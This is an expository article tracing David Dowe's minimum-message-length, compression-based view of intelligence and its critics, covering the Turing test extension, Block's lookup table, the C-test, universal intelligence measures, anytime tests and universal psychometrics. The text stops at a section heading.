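# David L. Dowe's compression-based view of intelligence: its influence and its critics

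## The 1997 proposal that an intelligent machine must compress what it knows

David L. Dowe, a computer scientist at Monash University in Melbourne, has argued since 1997 that intelligence requires inductive inference, which means finding a general pattern or theory behind a set of observations, and that inductive inference is a form of data compression. His argument rests on the statistical principle of minimum message length (MML), which holds that the best theory of some data is the one that minimises the total length of a message stating the theory and then the data given the theory. Dowe came to MML through Chris Wallace (1933–2004), who published it with David Boulton in 1968 and later wrote several papers with Dowe. Dowe (2010) recounts in *MML, Hybrid Bayesian Network Graphical Models, Statistical Consistency, Invariance and Uniqueness* that Wallace had argued for Bayesian statistics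 and Boulton for the most concise encoding, and that the two then found their positions were equivalent.

Dowe and the philosopher Alan Hajek (1997) first made the proposal in a nine-page technical report, *A computational extension to the Turing Test*. They proposed that a machine should have to both converse well and hold what it knows in compressed form to count as intelligent. A conference version followed in 1998, with a new title that began "A non-behavioural, computational extension".

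### Theories as short messages

The length of a message depends on the probability of the event it describes. One hundred tosses of a fair coin have 2^100 equally likely outcomes, so it takes 100 bits to specify which one occurred. In general, an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits to describe.

An MML message has two parts. The first encodes a theory H and takes −log₂ Pr(H) bits, where Pr(H) is the theory's prior probability, before considering the data. The second encodes the data D using that theory and takes −log₂ Pr(D|H) bits. The H that minimizes the total length also maximizes Pr(H) × Pr(D|H), so by Bayes's theorem it is the most probable theory given the data. A complicated theory lengthens the first part, so it is chosen only if it shortens the second part by more.

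Suppose a sender has to transmit the exact results of 100 coin tosses. The first bit says whether the coin is fair or biased. If it is biased, three more bits pick one of eight probabilities of heads, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, leaving out 0.5. Under the fair theory each toss takes one bit, so the message is always 101 bits long. If 80 tosses are heads and the sender announces a probability of 0.8, each head takes 0.32 bits and each tail 2.32. The data then take about 72 bits and the whole message about 76. That is 25 bits shorter than under the fair theory, which corresponds to odds of roughly 30 million to one in favour of the biased theory. With 55 heads, the best biased theory has a probability of 0.6, but the data still take about 100 bits and the whole message about 104, three more than under the fair theory. As the number of heads rises above 50, the biased theory first gives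 the shorter message at 61.

The sender in this example had only nine theories to choose from. Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed separately in the 1960s, widens the choice to every theory that a computer can run. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a given reference machine. A long run of alternating ones and zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A typical record of fair coin tosses has no program much shorter than the record itself. Changing the reference machine changes all the lengths by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for long strings but can matter a great deal for short ones. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. MML fits into this framework by requiring the program to have two parts. The first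 must set the machine up with a theory without outputting anything, and the second then makes the machine output the data.

That restriction separates two-part compression from one-part compression, which encodes the data without stating a separate theory. Solomonoff's method, the standard example of one-part compression, predicts with a weighted mixture of all the programs that fit the data so far and never chooses among them. In the coin example with 60 heads, the two-part message using "fair" is 101 bits long and the one using "biased, 0.6" is slightly longer, so MML picks "fair". A one-part coder mixes all nine theories, weighting each by its prior probability and its fit. The mixture encodes the same tosses in about 100 bits, less than any of the two-part messages, and gives the next toss a 0.56 chance of heads. That forecast is sensible, but it matches none of the nine theories and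 doesn't explain anything about the coin.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, make the same point with an example from physics. An average of the predictions of Ptolemy, Newton and Einstein may predict well, but it is not an account of the laws of nature. Dowe even denies that "Solomonoff induction", the usual name for the method, is induction.

Dowe also has a technical reason for insisting on two parts, since a method that aims at prediction can settle on a wrong theory and stay there however much data arrives. In one of his examples, numbers are drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, either whole or with a gap in it. The estimator that minimises expected prediction error always reports no gap, even when the numbers come only from below 0.001 and above 0.999, because the data never make a gap quite certain and the penalty for giving zero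 probability to something that then happens is infinite. MML finds the gap. A full mixture over possible gaps would also predict well enough here, because it doesn't have to choose a single model as the predictive estimator does, but it would never produce the statement that there is a gap, which is what matters to Dowe.

### From the Turing test to a demand for compression

In the test that Alan Turing described in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Dowe and Hajek's case for adding a requirement, as Dowe and his later co-authors restate it, runs as follows:

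1. The judge in a Turing test has only the machine's behaviour to go on.
2. A machine that looked up every reply in a giant table could in principle produce the right behaviour, and it would not be intelligent.
3. Learning by inductive inference is central to intelligence.
4. Inductive inference is two-part compression.
5. A machine should therefore have to pass the Turing test and also hold a compressed representation of what it is talking about.

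The giant table is best known from the philosopher Ned Block. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) uses "intelligent" to mean something like having thought or reason, and describes a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and it continues this way until the hour ends. Block concluded that such a machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the same objection to Turing's test in 1956.

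*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) is mainly about a small program that scored near the human average. In it, Sanghi and Dowe also list rote learning, deduction and induction as traits that human intelligence seems to need. They call induction perhaps the most impressive of these, since people put Newton, Darwin and Einstein on any list of great minds chiefly for the theories they inferred. They also quote the requirement that, besides passing the test, the machine must have "a concise, compressed representation of the subject domain".

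A table fails this requirement because it needs an entry for every turn a conversation might take, and the number of possible turns multiplies with each added word, while a theory of the subject doesn't grow that way. Better prediction is another reason to prefer the theory. Dowe and Hajek raised this as a question, and Wallace answered informally that if two theories fit the data equally well, we should expect the one with the higher prior probability, which takes fewer bits to state, to predict better. On this view, compression is a practical advantage as well as a mark of intelligence.

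### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a closed room who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe write that one aim of the 1997 proposal was to dismiss Searle's objection completely. In his handbook chapter, Dowe treats the room as a lookup table that a compressed representation should improve on.

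Requiring compression answers Searle's Chinese room argument if the man's rule book is a lookup table, but the argument doesn't need a table. If the man instead carried out a short, highly compressed program by hand, he would still understand no Chinese, and the argument would keep whatever force it had. Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal in which Searle published, recalls its point as being that a program for understanding Chinese would not really understand it, which doesn't depend on the program's length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, which Dowe wrote with the philosopher Graham Oppy, distinguishes Searle's case from Block's. Block imagines behaviour produced by brute force, while Searle treats the man's work as one instance of digital computation, so his conclusion, if it holds, applies to every computer.

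The 1997 proposal answers Block's table but does little to answer Searle's argument. A defender of compression can reply to Searle that understanding a subject consists in having a short and accurate theory of it, so the man together with his program does understand. That is a substantial claim about understanding, and it does not follow from the premise that induction is compression. Others have declined to argue with Searle's premise that no mere manipulator of symbols could be intelligent. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calls it an article of faith.

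### Whether anyone needs to look inside

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, also argues that the table is no threat. He accepts Block's logic that a table could pass, so passing does not strictly entail intelligence, but he argues that the table would be too large to store. English carries about one bit of information per character, and each further bit that the judge can type doubles the number of conversations the table must cover. A generous estimate of the universe's storage capacity is 10^200 bits. A table of that size could cover only about 670 bits of conversation, which is 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. Even if that estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, a conversation of 800 words would exhaust the table.

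A machine might pass a single conversation because it had stored just the right replies. Shieber answers this objection with an idea from interactive proofs, a technique in computer science in which a questioner becomes convinced of something by posing random challenges. A machine that can handle fewer than half of all possible exchanges has about a one in 10^27 chance of handling three quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen ones. If a machine keeps passing, a judge can infer, with a negligible risk of error, that it has a general ability that no table of stored replies could hold.

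Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, tightened the limit by accounting for the time signals need to cross the store. A table the size of the universe could not reply while the judge is waiting. At the physical limit of storage density, a table could pass a test of at most about 27 seconds. For a machine one mile in radius that stores a terabit per cubic centimetre, the maximum is 5.6 seconds.

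Shieber's argument is strong, and it removes one motive for the compression requirement, because nobody has to open a machine to find out whether it is Block's table. But it establishes little about how concise the machine is. Shieber shows only that a test can check that storage does not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, and a sprawling, badly organised program can easily meet that condition. He claims only that Block's objection fails. Oppy and Dowe, discussing a similar argument from physics, point out that ruling out the table does not rule out every other way of merely simulating intelligence. The case for looking inside the machine now depends on whether conciseness matters for its own sake, that is, on the premise that induction is central to intelligence.

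Dowe and Hajek also suggested a purely behavioural way to make the test harder, by having the machine act as the judge. Sanghi and Dowe compare passing the ordinary test to writing a good academic paper, judging the test to refereeing, and judging the judges to sitting on an editorial board. They add that all these harder tests could apparently be conducted as conversations within Turing's original format. If so, a clever enough interrogator can already demand a great deal of the machine without inspecting how it works.

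McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, instead disputes the assumption that the table is stupid. He names Dowe and Hajek among those who take this for granted, and interprets their requirement as meaning that a program must be of reasonable size. He supposes that cognitive science may one day produce a working computational model of a mind. Programmers routinely use mechanical rules to convert programs into faster equivalents, and one such conversion would work out every reply in advance and store them all. This would produce Block's table without any person having to think up its contents. McDermott argues that if the original program had mental states, it is hard to see why the optimised version should lack them. Oppy and Dowe also think it is not completely obvious that Block's creature has no intelligence at all.

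McDermott's case also shows that the compression requirement is ambiguous. His table would fill an enormous amount of storage, but its Kolmogorov complexity is low because a short program (the model of the mind plus the conversion rules) generates all of it. The table therefore counts as highly compressed if compression is measured by the shortest possible description. Dowe and Hajek can exclude it only if their requirement applies to the representation that the machine actually holds and uses.

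### Measuring how compressed a mind is

That reading makes the requirement harder to apply. A person's knowledge is not stored in a file whose length can be measured. One can count the bits in a program, but the count includes routines unrelated to the subject, and the program does not mark which bits are its theory and which are leftover data. The "subject domain" of an open conversation is anything people talk about. The length of a description also depends on the reference machine, and Dowe accepts that choosing one amounts to choosing a Bayesian prior. Because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, no general procedure could certify that a representation is as short as possible.

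Some of these difficulties are less serious than they look. Comparing "fair" with "biased" required only two message lengths in the same code, not the shortest possible message, and two explicit theories of the same data can always be compared this way. Kolmogorov complexity also has computable substitutes. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length and so penalises short programs that take a very long time. Neither method helps with a brain, or with any machine whose theory nobody can write out.

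The more practical answer was to set the machine problems instead of inspecting it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe the 1997 idea as bringing inductive inference problems into the Turing test, and remark that its proposers "arguably called it non-behavioural". As they describe it, the examiner looks at the machine's answers and infers compression from its success at problems that call for it. This is a weaker requirement than the one Sanghi and Dowe quote, since a machine might solve the problems some other way, but an examiner can apply it. Hernández-Orallo's C-test took this approach in 1998, using letter series of calculated difficulty. Matthew Mahoney's later text-compression benchmark instead ranks programs by the size of the compressed file.

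### Induction and the rest of intelligence

Even a perfect measure of inductive ability might miss much of what people mean by intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call this the main controversy over all such tests, and they acknowledge that some people whom everyone considers intelligent excel only at particular abilities. They reply that induction requires other abilities. Inferring a theory takes memory, to store observations and match them against models, and deduction, to check that a model is consistent with itself and with the observations. A test of induction therefore also tests memory and deduction indirectly.

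The reply shows that a good inducer needs some memory and some power of deduction, but not that someone with a great deal of either must be good at induction. Dowe's own examples count against that stronger claim. He lists at least four components of intelligence: memory, deductive inference, inductive inference and the ability to take direct instruction. A strong chess player uses all of them. Induction and instruction supply rules of thumb, such as the rough equality of a queen and three minor pieces, while memory and deduction carry out the search through possible moves. A mathematician checking a proof, or a person checking a finished Sudoku, uses mostly deduction and memory. Dowe asks whether such people should be called intelligent when the work is difficult, and he plainly expects the answer to be yes. The list of Newton, Darwin and Einstein doesn't settle the matter either, because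 it reflects which achievements are praised most, and an ability can be essential even if nobody praises it.

Dowe and Hajek claim that the inductive part of intelligence is equivalent to two-part compression, a narrower claim than the slogan that intelligence is compression. Dowe attributes that stronger claim to the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, and a similar, earlier one to Hernández-Orallo, who reached it independently of the Monash work. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe the ability to make inductive inferences as necessary for intelligence, "though possibly 'not sufficient'".

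## From letter series to a universal test, 1998 to 2011

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, independently reached a view close to Dowe's at about the same time. He defined intelligence as the ability to comprehend, meaning to identify the predominant pattern in some evidence. He wrote a test, the C-test, whereas Dowe and Hajek had asked for a compressed representation inside the machine. The subject sees a series of letters and supplies the next one, and the questions look like those in an ordinary IQ test.

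Hernández-Orallo calculated the difficulty of each letter series in advance, from the programs that could print it. Psychologists usually measure a question's difficulty by giving it to many people and counting the wrong answers, so their scale depends on who took the test.

### Difficulty from program length

The calculation uses Levin's Kt, which here is the smallest sum of length in bits and base-2 logarithm of running time among the programs that print the series. Doubling a program's running time therefore adds one bit to its total. Counting time makes the minimum computable. Once a search has found a program with a total of 12, any program with a lower total must be shorter than 12 bits and finish in fewer than 4,096 steps, so only a limited number of candidates remain to run. If time were not counted, the search would include short programs that keep running, and no general method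 could determine whether they would ever print the series.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reprint three of the series. The easiest, a, d, g, j, has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, because each letter comes three places after the last. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g. It alternates between a, z, y, x, which moves back one letter at a time, and a, c, e, which moves forward two. The series c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14 and continues with d.

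Many series have more than one reasonable continuation. The series 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, by doubling, or with 14, by adding two, then four, then six. Hernández-Orallo therefore kept only series in which no other pattern was about as simple as the shortest one, and he required that pattern to explain every letter without exceptions. The first requirement also makes the choice of reference machine matter less, because changing the machine is less likely to change which of two explanations is shorter when their lengths differ greatly.

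Hernández-Orallo gave the C-test to people who also took a conventional IQ test, and the two sets of scores correlated highly. This was encouraging because nobody had fitted the C-test's difficulty scale to human performance. But the correlation shows only that the two tests rank people similarly, not what a machine's score would mean.

### A small program with a near-average IQ

In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and Dowe partly answered that question with a program of about 960 lines of Perl. It searched each test item for keywords to identify its type, then applied a fixed procedure. Given a series of numbers, for example, it checked for an arithmetic or geometric progression, a Fibonacci series or one of a few other stock patterns. The program averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, against a supposed human average of 100.

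The program's scores varied widely. It averaged 105.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck and scored 108 on another, but it scored only 84, 60 and 59 on the remaining three. Sanghi and Dowe found that it did well on mathematics and pattern recognition and badly on general knowledge and language. They helped it by retyping most of the questions in a format it could read. When they could not present a question, as with pictures, they gave the program the score expected from guessing. Of the nine kinds of question they discuss, the program handled only two, continuing a series and finding letters that complete words.

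Sanghi and Dowe took no firm position on whether the program was intelligent. They attributed its success to how little intelligence it takes to administer an IQ test, which is a list of questions with known answers. The questions do not depend on the subject's earlier answers, whereas a judge in Turing's test can follow up on a reply.

They drew no conclusion about the C-test, and the program never took it. Hernández-Orallo had planned to give the C-test to machines, but he and Dowe later wrote that the unexpected result of 2003 confirmed the test's "important limitations". It might measure a part of intelligence, they wrote, but it was not universal. The 2003 result isn't enough to show this, because a list of stock patterns that works on Eysenck's tests might fail on series generated by a computer. The calculation of Kt provides the missing evidence. To establish that a series has a complexity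 of 12, the examiner has to search through short programs until one prints it, and that program also prints the next letter. A machine could therefore answer every question correctly by running the examiner's search, even if it could do nothing else.

### Performance in every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended the idea from series to environments in which the subject acts. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, observed that a machine can have a body, sensors and surroundings totally unlike ours, and their definition assumes nothing about any of these. An agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum of the total reward it can expect in every computable environment:

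Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward, which cannot exceed 1. The weights follow the universal distribution, so environments with shorter programs count for more.

Suppose a ball appears at random in one of three cells and the agent has three buttons, one for each cell. Pressing the matching button earns a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. A perfect player earns a total of 1, and a robot that always presses the first button averages 1/3. If the shortest program for this environment is 10 bits long, the environment adds 1/1,024 to the perfect player's intelligence score and, on average, a third of that to the robot's.

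Legg and Hutter described their measure as a generalisation of the C-test from passive to active environments. Acting requires planning as well as prediction, so the change partly answers the complaint that the C-test measured only induction. The measure also has a formal upper limit, which is the score that would be achieved by AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that no computer can run exactly.

Legg and Hutter had listed universal intelligence as a test in a table beside the C-test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe redrew the table, listing universal intelligence as a definition and putting a question mark in the place for the test. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity (K), run infinitely many environments or observe an agent for an infinite time in each. The score also depends on the reference machine, because the environments with the largest weights can differ greatly from one machine to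 another.

They argued that a finite sample would not have been enough, because the weights fall so steeply. The roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 or less carry about 95 per cent of the total weight. Many of the simplest, such as one that always returns the same observation and reward, are useless for telling agents apart. An agent that solved every trivial problem and nothing else could outscore a highly intelligent one that was careless with easy problems.

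### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed their anytime test to adapt to any subject, human, animal or machine, and to give a usable score whenever the examiner stops it. They first restricted the test to environments that are balanced and reward-sensitive. A balanced environment has rewards between −1 and 1 and gives a random agent an average of zero, so an agent gains nothing on average by acting quickly but aimlessly. In a reward-sensitive environment, at least two courses of action lead to different rewards from every point, even after a mistake that the agent can never undo. Some positions in draughts break this rule because every available move loses.

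They also replace K with a version of Kt that adds the logarithm of the environment's slowest response to the length of its program. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Set the complexity level to 1 and the time limit to one microsecond.
2. Choose an unused environment at about that level and let the agent act until time runs out.
3. Record the average reward. If the agent has stopped acting, the waiting time dilutes its earlier rewards, so it cannot make one lucky move and then rest.
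4. Raise or lower the complexity in proportion to the reward. At level 8, an average reward of 0.5 moves the agent up to 10, and −0.5 moves it down to 6.
5. Lengthen the time limit by half and return to step 2.
6. When the test stops, average the rewards over all the environments.

The proportional change in step 4 prevents one form of cheating. If any negative reward lowered the difficulty by a fixed amount, an agent could do well on an easy environment, get a slightly negative reward on the next one to return to the easier level, and repeat this indefinitely. Under the actual rule, an agent must receive a large negative reward to lower the difficulty by a large amount.

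The time limit soon reaches human speed, passing one second after 35 environments, which together take about three seconds. But those early environments still count toward the average. A 20-minute test has room for about 50 environments, and a person who needs four seconds for a move could not act in the first 38. Even with perfect play in the rest, that person would score about a quarter. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intend speed to count for more in a short test, and they let the examiner start with a longer limit when something is known about the subject. But the examiner's choice then affects the score, which is awkward for a test meant to treat all subjects alike.

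They acknowledge that complexity is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. An environment may have an elaborate region that only one sequence of actions in a million reaches, so most agents will experience the environment as simple. They maintain, however, that an environment with a short description must be easy. Their own remarks on Go make this doubtful, since its rules are shorter than those of chess, yet playing it well is hard. They answer that learning the rules is different from playing optimally, but a test that rewards winning measures more than knowledge of the rules.

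### The choice of reference machine

Bill Hibbard, in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009), argued that Legg and Hutter's measure is biased unless something constrains the reference machine. He proposed excluding every environment below some minimum complexity, which removes the few simple ones that dominate the score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe agreed that this would reduce the dependence on the reference machine, but objected that nothing determines where to set the minimum, that weak subjects need easy environments, and that complex environments take a long time to give a reliable result. Their adaptive test starts with easy environments and moves on to harder ones if the subject succeeds, so it gains some of the benefit of Hibbard's proposal without a fixed cut-off.

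In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that, under the original definition, for any computable way of behaving, however foolish, one can choose a reference machine that gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. The fixed difference in program length between two machines is harmless when one compares long strings, but it matters here because an environment's weight falls exponentially with program length, so ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of 1,024.

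One of their constructions uses a machine that gives more weight to environments where any departure from a chosen policy leads permanently to a state without reward. The anytime test excludes pure traps of this kind, because a reward-sensitive environment has no dead ends. But the rule requires only that two courses of action differ in reward, and the difference can be tiny. The algorithm also still takes the reference machine as an explicit input. The anytime test fixes the infinite sums, the uncomputable weights and the concentration on trivial environments. It also reduces the dependence on the machine, but it gives no reason to prefer one machine to another.

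### Twenty people against Q-learning

The first trial on people came a year later, in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011). The researchers gave a simplified version of the test to 20 staff and doctoral students from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation and updates it after every step. The set of exercises was fixed, so neither the difficulty nor the time limit adapted to the subject.

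Each subject faced seven environments with three to nine cells. Two other agents, Good and Evil, moved between the cells by repeating a fixed sequence of actions, with Good leaving positive rewards and Evil negative ones. The subject could see everything but had to discover which agent was which. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, rather than suggestive ones such as a skull and crossbones for Evil. The smallest environment lasted 20 steps and the largest 80, and the seven together lasted 350.

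| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation of reward with complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference in means was not significant. If people and Q-learning were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about half the time. The number of cells made no significant difference either. Reward fell as the environments became more complex. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues measured complexity by compressing the sequence that Good and Evil followed. When each environment size was considered separately, the fall was significant at all seven sizes for Q-learning but at only two for people. One possible reason is that people carried what they had learned from one exercise to the next, while the algorithm started afresh.

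Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took the result as evidence against their own test. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so a test that put it level with university researchers had failed to measure the real difference. They offered some possible explanations, including that the sample was small, that the environments were simplified, and that they had tuned the algorithm by trying 400 combinations of settings on environments of this kind. They still concluded that the test was probably not general enough, and they suspected that the universal distribution was at fault. It favours very simple patterns and leaves almost no room for rich interaction, even in environments with long descriptions.

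This verdict is hard to reconcile with Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's claim a year earlier that a general, well-founded test provides a definition of intelligence. If the test defined intelligence, the right conclusion would have been that Q-learning was about as intelligent as the people. Rejecting that conclusion was reasonable, but it meant trusting an ordinary judgement about who is intelligent over the mathematics. The theory then has to agree with judgements that it was supposed to replace.

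A companion experiment supports their suspicion about the environments. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, compared Q-learning over 10,000 steps with three agents that learn nothing. One moved at random, one stepped towards Good whenever Good was in a neighbouring cell, and an "oracle" knew where Good would go next. In an example with eight cells, these three averaged about 0, 0.5 and 0.83 respectively, while Q-learning slowly climbed to 0.625. Across many environments, only Q-learning's reward clearly fell as complexity rose. The experimenters took this as a sign that their complexity measure captures the difficulty of a task. It captures the difficulty of learning the pattern, but an agent built to follow Good can collect much of the reward without learning any pattern.

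### Two replies from 2011

An environment generated at random from the universal distribution almost never contains another agent worth understanding. One remedy is to use a different distribution. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence evolved among other living things. They cite a comparison in which chimpanzees and children had similar skills with physical objects but children were better at social tasks.

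Their "Darwin-Wallace distribution" fills an environment with agents drawn from a universal distribution and lets them interact. Agents with low average rewards are more likely to die, and new ones replace them. The environment sometimes changes completely, so agents don't benefit from adapting to one place. As the process runs, a growing share of the survivors should be agents that cope well with one another. A test would place its subject among these survivors.

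The proposal addresses a real omission, since Good and Evil in the human trial never responded to anyone, but it adds more arbitrary choices than it removes. It needs one reference machine for environments and another for agents, as well as a population size, a death rate, a rate of environmental change and a running time. It also leaves out reproduction and mutation, so a sophisticated agent can appear only by chance. An agent whose shortest program has 100 bits would appear about once in 10^30 draws. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concede that the distribution is uncomputable and hard to apply. For practical use, they suggest testing a group of agents, keeping the best and using them to populate the next, harder test. They reported no trial of this method, so it remained unknown whether it would separate people from Q-learning.

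They also said that social environments had taken them far from "intelligence as compression". Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and Das (2011) tried to restore the connection in *Compression and intelligence*, while rejecting what they called a naive view of that slogan. An agent that wants to anticipate others has to model their behaviour, and a good model compresses it. To cooperate, it also has to tell others what it has found, which is practical with a single short theory but not with a weighted mixture of every available model. They concluded that two-part compression suits agents with limited resources, especially cooperative ones, better than one-part compression does.

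The argument from communication gives Dowe's preference for explicit theories a practical basis it had lacked, but establishes less than he wanted. In the coin example with 60 heads out of 100, an agent could tell its partner "the coin is fair" and still bet on the mixture's forecast of 0.56. An agent must be able to produce a theory to communicate, but it can reason in some other way. Two agents with the same data and prior could even compute the same mixture separately instead of sending it.

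Competition also limits how well agents can model each other. In Dowe's "elusive model paradox", one agent tries to meet another that is trying to avoid it. If both can infer any computable pattern, each must predict an agent that is predicting it, and some decisions cannot be made in finite time. Hibbard had studied an equivalent game, in which one player tries to match the other's choice of heads or tails. In a message to Hibbard titled *Compression/prediction inference in intelligence, Matching pennies, elusive model paradox*, Dowe (2011) pointed out the overlap and noted that Hibbard's recent work cited the anytime test.

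The communication argument does not address the failure of the human trial. Neither the people nor Q-learning had anyone to communicate with, and a preference for two-part compression does not determine which environments a test should contain. An examiner could apply the argument by asking the subject to explain a pattern to a partner who then has to use the explanation, but Dowe and colleagues argued for a kind of compression and did not propose a new test.

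## "The Measure of All Minds" and the move from one score to many abilities, 2012 to 2018

In the 2011 trial, Q-learning scored about as well as university researchers. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo did not give up on a test for every kind of subject, but they became more cautious about how soon anyone could build one. Over the next few years, Hernández-Orallo moved from a single score towards a profile of abilities.

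In February 2011 IBM's program Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. The psychologist Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, proposed that computers should take IQ tests instead, and offered to have the journal's editorial board write a new set for Watson. In their first statement after the trial, *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied that the small Perl program of 2003 had already gone some way towards meeting his challenge. The program was a third-year undergraduate project that had taken a quarter of a semester's work.

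The board could write questions that the program would fail, but somebody would then improve the program, and the board would have to write new questions. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare this to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A question chosen because current machines fail it separates people from those machines, but it does not necessarily measure intelligence.

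### Why an IQ test does not transfer to machines

Psychologists rely on results from many people to establish what an IQ test measures and how hard each question is. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency in a statistical factor called g. A test that correlates strongly with g has a high "g loading", so a person's score on it predicts a good deal about how they will do on other mental tests.

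All of these quantities depend on a population, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that machines do not form one. A machine can behave in any way a programmer can write down, including failing easy questions and answering hard ones, so there is no average machine to compare it with. A simple program can complete a series, which has a high g loading in people, while the machines of the time found it hard to read distorted letters, which presumably has a very low g loading. The correlations that justify an IQ test for people therefore give no reason to trust a machine's score.

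Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted to use information theory to define an ability, and the difficulty of each question, before anyone took the test. The C-test already had calculated difficulties. Sanghi and Dowe had not reported a C-test result in 2003, but Dowe and Hernández-Orallo now wrote that the Perl program had solved some C-test problems of high complexity and could score slightly better than people overall. They called this "a fatal torpedo" for their research plan, although they thought the mathematical link between such questions and inductive inference was unharmed. They were right about the link, since a program's score cannot change what the shortest explanation of a series is. But calculating difficulty only removes the dependence on a population, so a narrow program can still pass.

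They concluded that a test for a machine the examiner knows nothing about must be universal, meaning valid for people, other animals, machines and groups of any of these. They accepted that such a test would be less precise than one made for a known kind of subject, and expected the work to take several decades.

### Universality as a matter of degree

A year later, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) asked in *On the universality of cognitive tests* whether a universal test was possible at all. (The journal *Adaptive Behavior* published the paper in 2014 as *How universal can an intelligence test be?*) They separated a task from the interface through which a subject meets it. One of their examples is Kate Allatt, whom others believed to be in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. A universal test keeps the task the same for everyone and changes the interface,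 which must not give away part of the solution or hide information the subject needs.

The examiner has to adjust the test's timing to the subject, both how long it sees the information and how long it has to respond. The chimpanzee Ayumu can note where the numerals 1 to 9 are on a screen after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, which is too short for most people to locate even one. Plants, if they have cognition at all, work far more slowly than animals. The examiner also has to find a channel the subject can perceive, a suitable level of detail, and a reward it wants. Watching an unfamiliar subject's habits may be the only way to discover what it wants.

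Dowe and Hernández-Orallo define the subject's result as its best score over all possible settings. This is fair in principle, but the examiner can never be sure of having found the best setting, so the test tends to underestimate the subject. After a poor score, the examiner can't tell whether to try an easier task or a different interface. A long search risks overestimating the subject, because the examiner may end up training it instead of measuring it.

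They therefore set out five levels of universality. At level 1 the examiner knows the right timing and detail, the channel, the subject's rewards, and which thing in the environment is the subject. Each higher level removes one of these pieces of knowledge, in that order, until at level 5 the examiner doesn't know whether there is a subject at all. They write that a fully universal test that works in a reasonable time is "just a theoretical idea", though a test might be universal within a simple environment or when some of this information is available.

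Compression matters most directly at level 5, where the problem resembles the search for extraterrestrial signals. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest analysing a possible message with MML or Solomonoff's method. A message should have structure without merely repeating itself, so a signal with very little information may come from a regular source such as a pulsar, and one that cannot be compressed may be noise.

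They also reinterpreted the 2011 trial as evidence that the test did not measure intelligence properly. In their view, the trial did not count against the test's universality, because people and Q-learning had done the same exercises through different interfaces. The distinction is sound, but it means that solving the interface problem would not fix the 2011 test's more serious fault.

### Universal psychometrics

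Universal psychometrics is the measurement of cognitive abilities in humans, other animals and machines within one framework. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and M. Victoria Hernández-Lloreda set it out in a 2012 report and a 2014 article. An examiner may use different tests for different subjects as long as they measure the same ability, so the framework does not require a universal test. In his *Preface* (2017) to *The Measure of All Minds*, Hernández-Orallo extends the field to behavioural features in general and to any interactive system, including hybrids and collectives.

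In a short conference statement, *Measuring (machine) intelligence universally*, Hernández-Orallo names Wallace's MML principle and Dowe and Hajek's compression test among the work that led to the field. The statement keeps the premise from Dowe's thesis that a theory of computation can define an ability such as induction without reference to people, but drops the requirement that a machine hold a compressed representation of its subject. Its measure of difficulty comes from Levin's work and Hernández-Orallo's C-test, and does not require a two-part message.

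### Difficulty from the solution instead of the task

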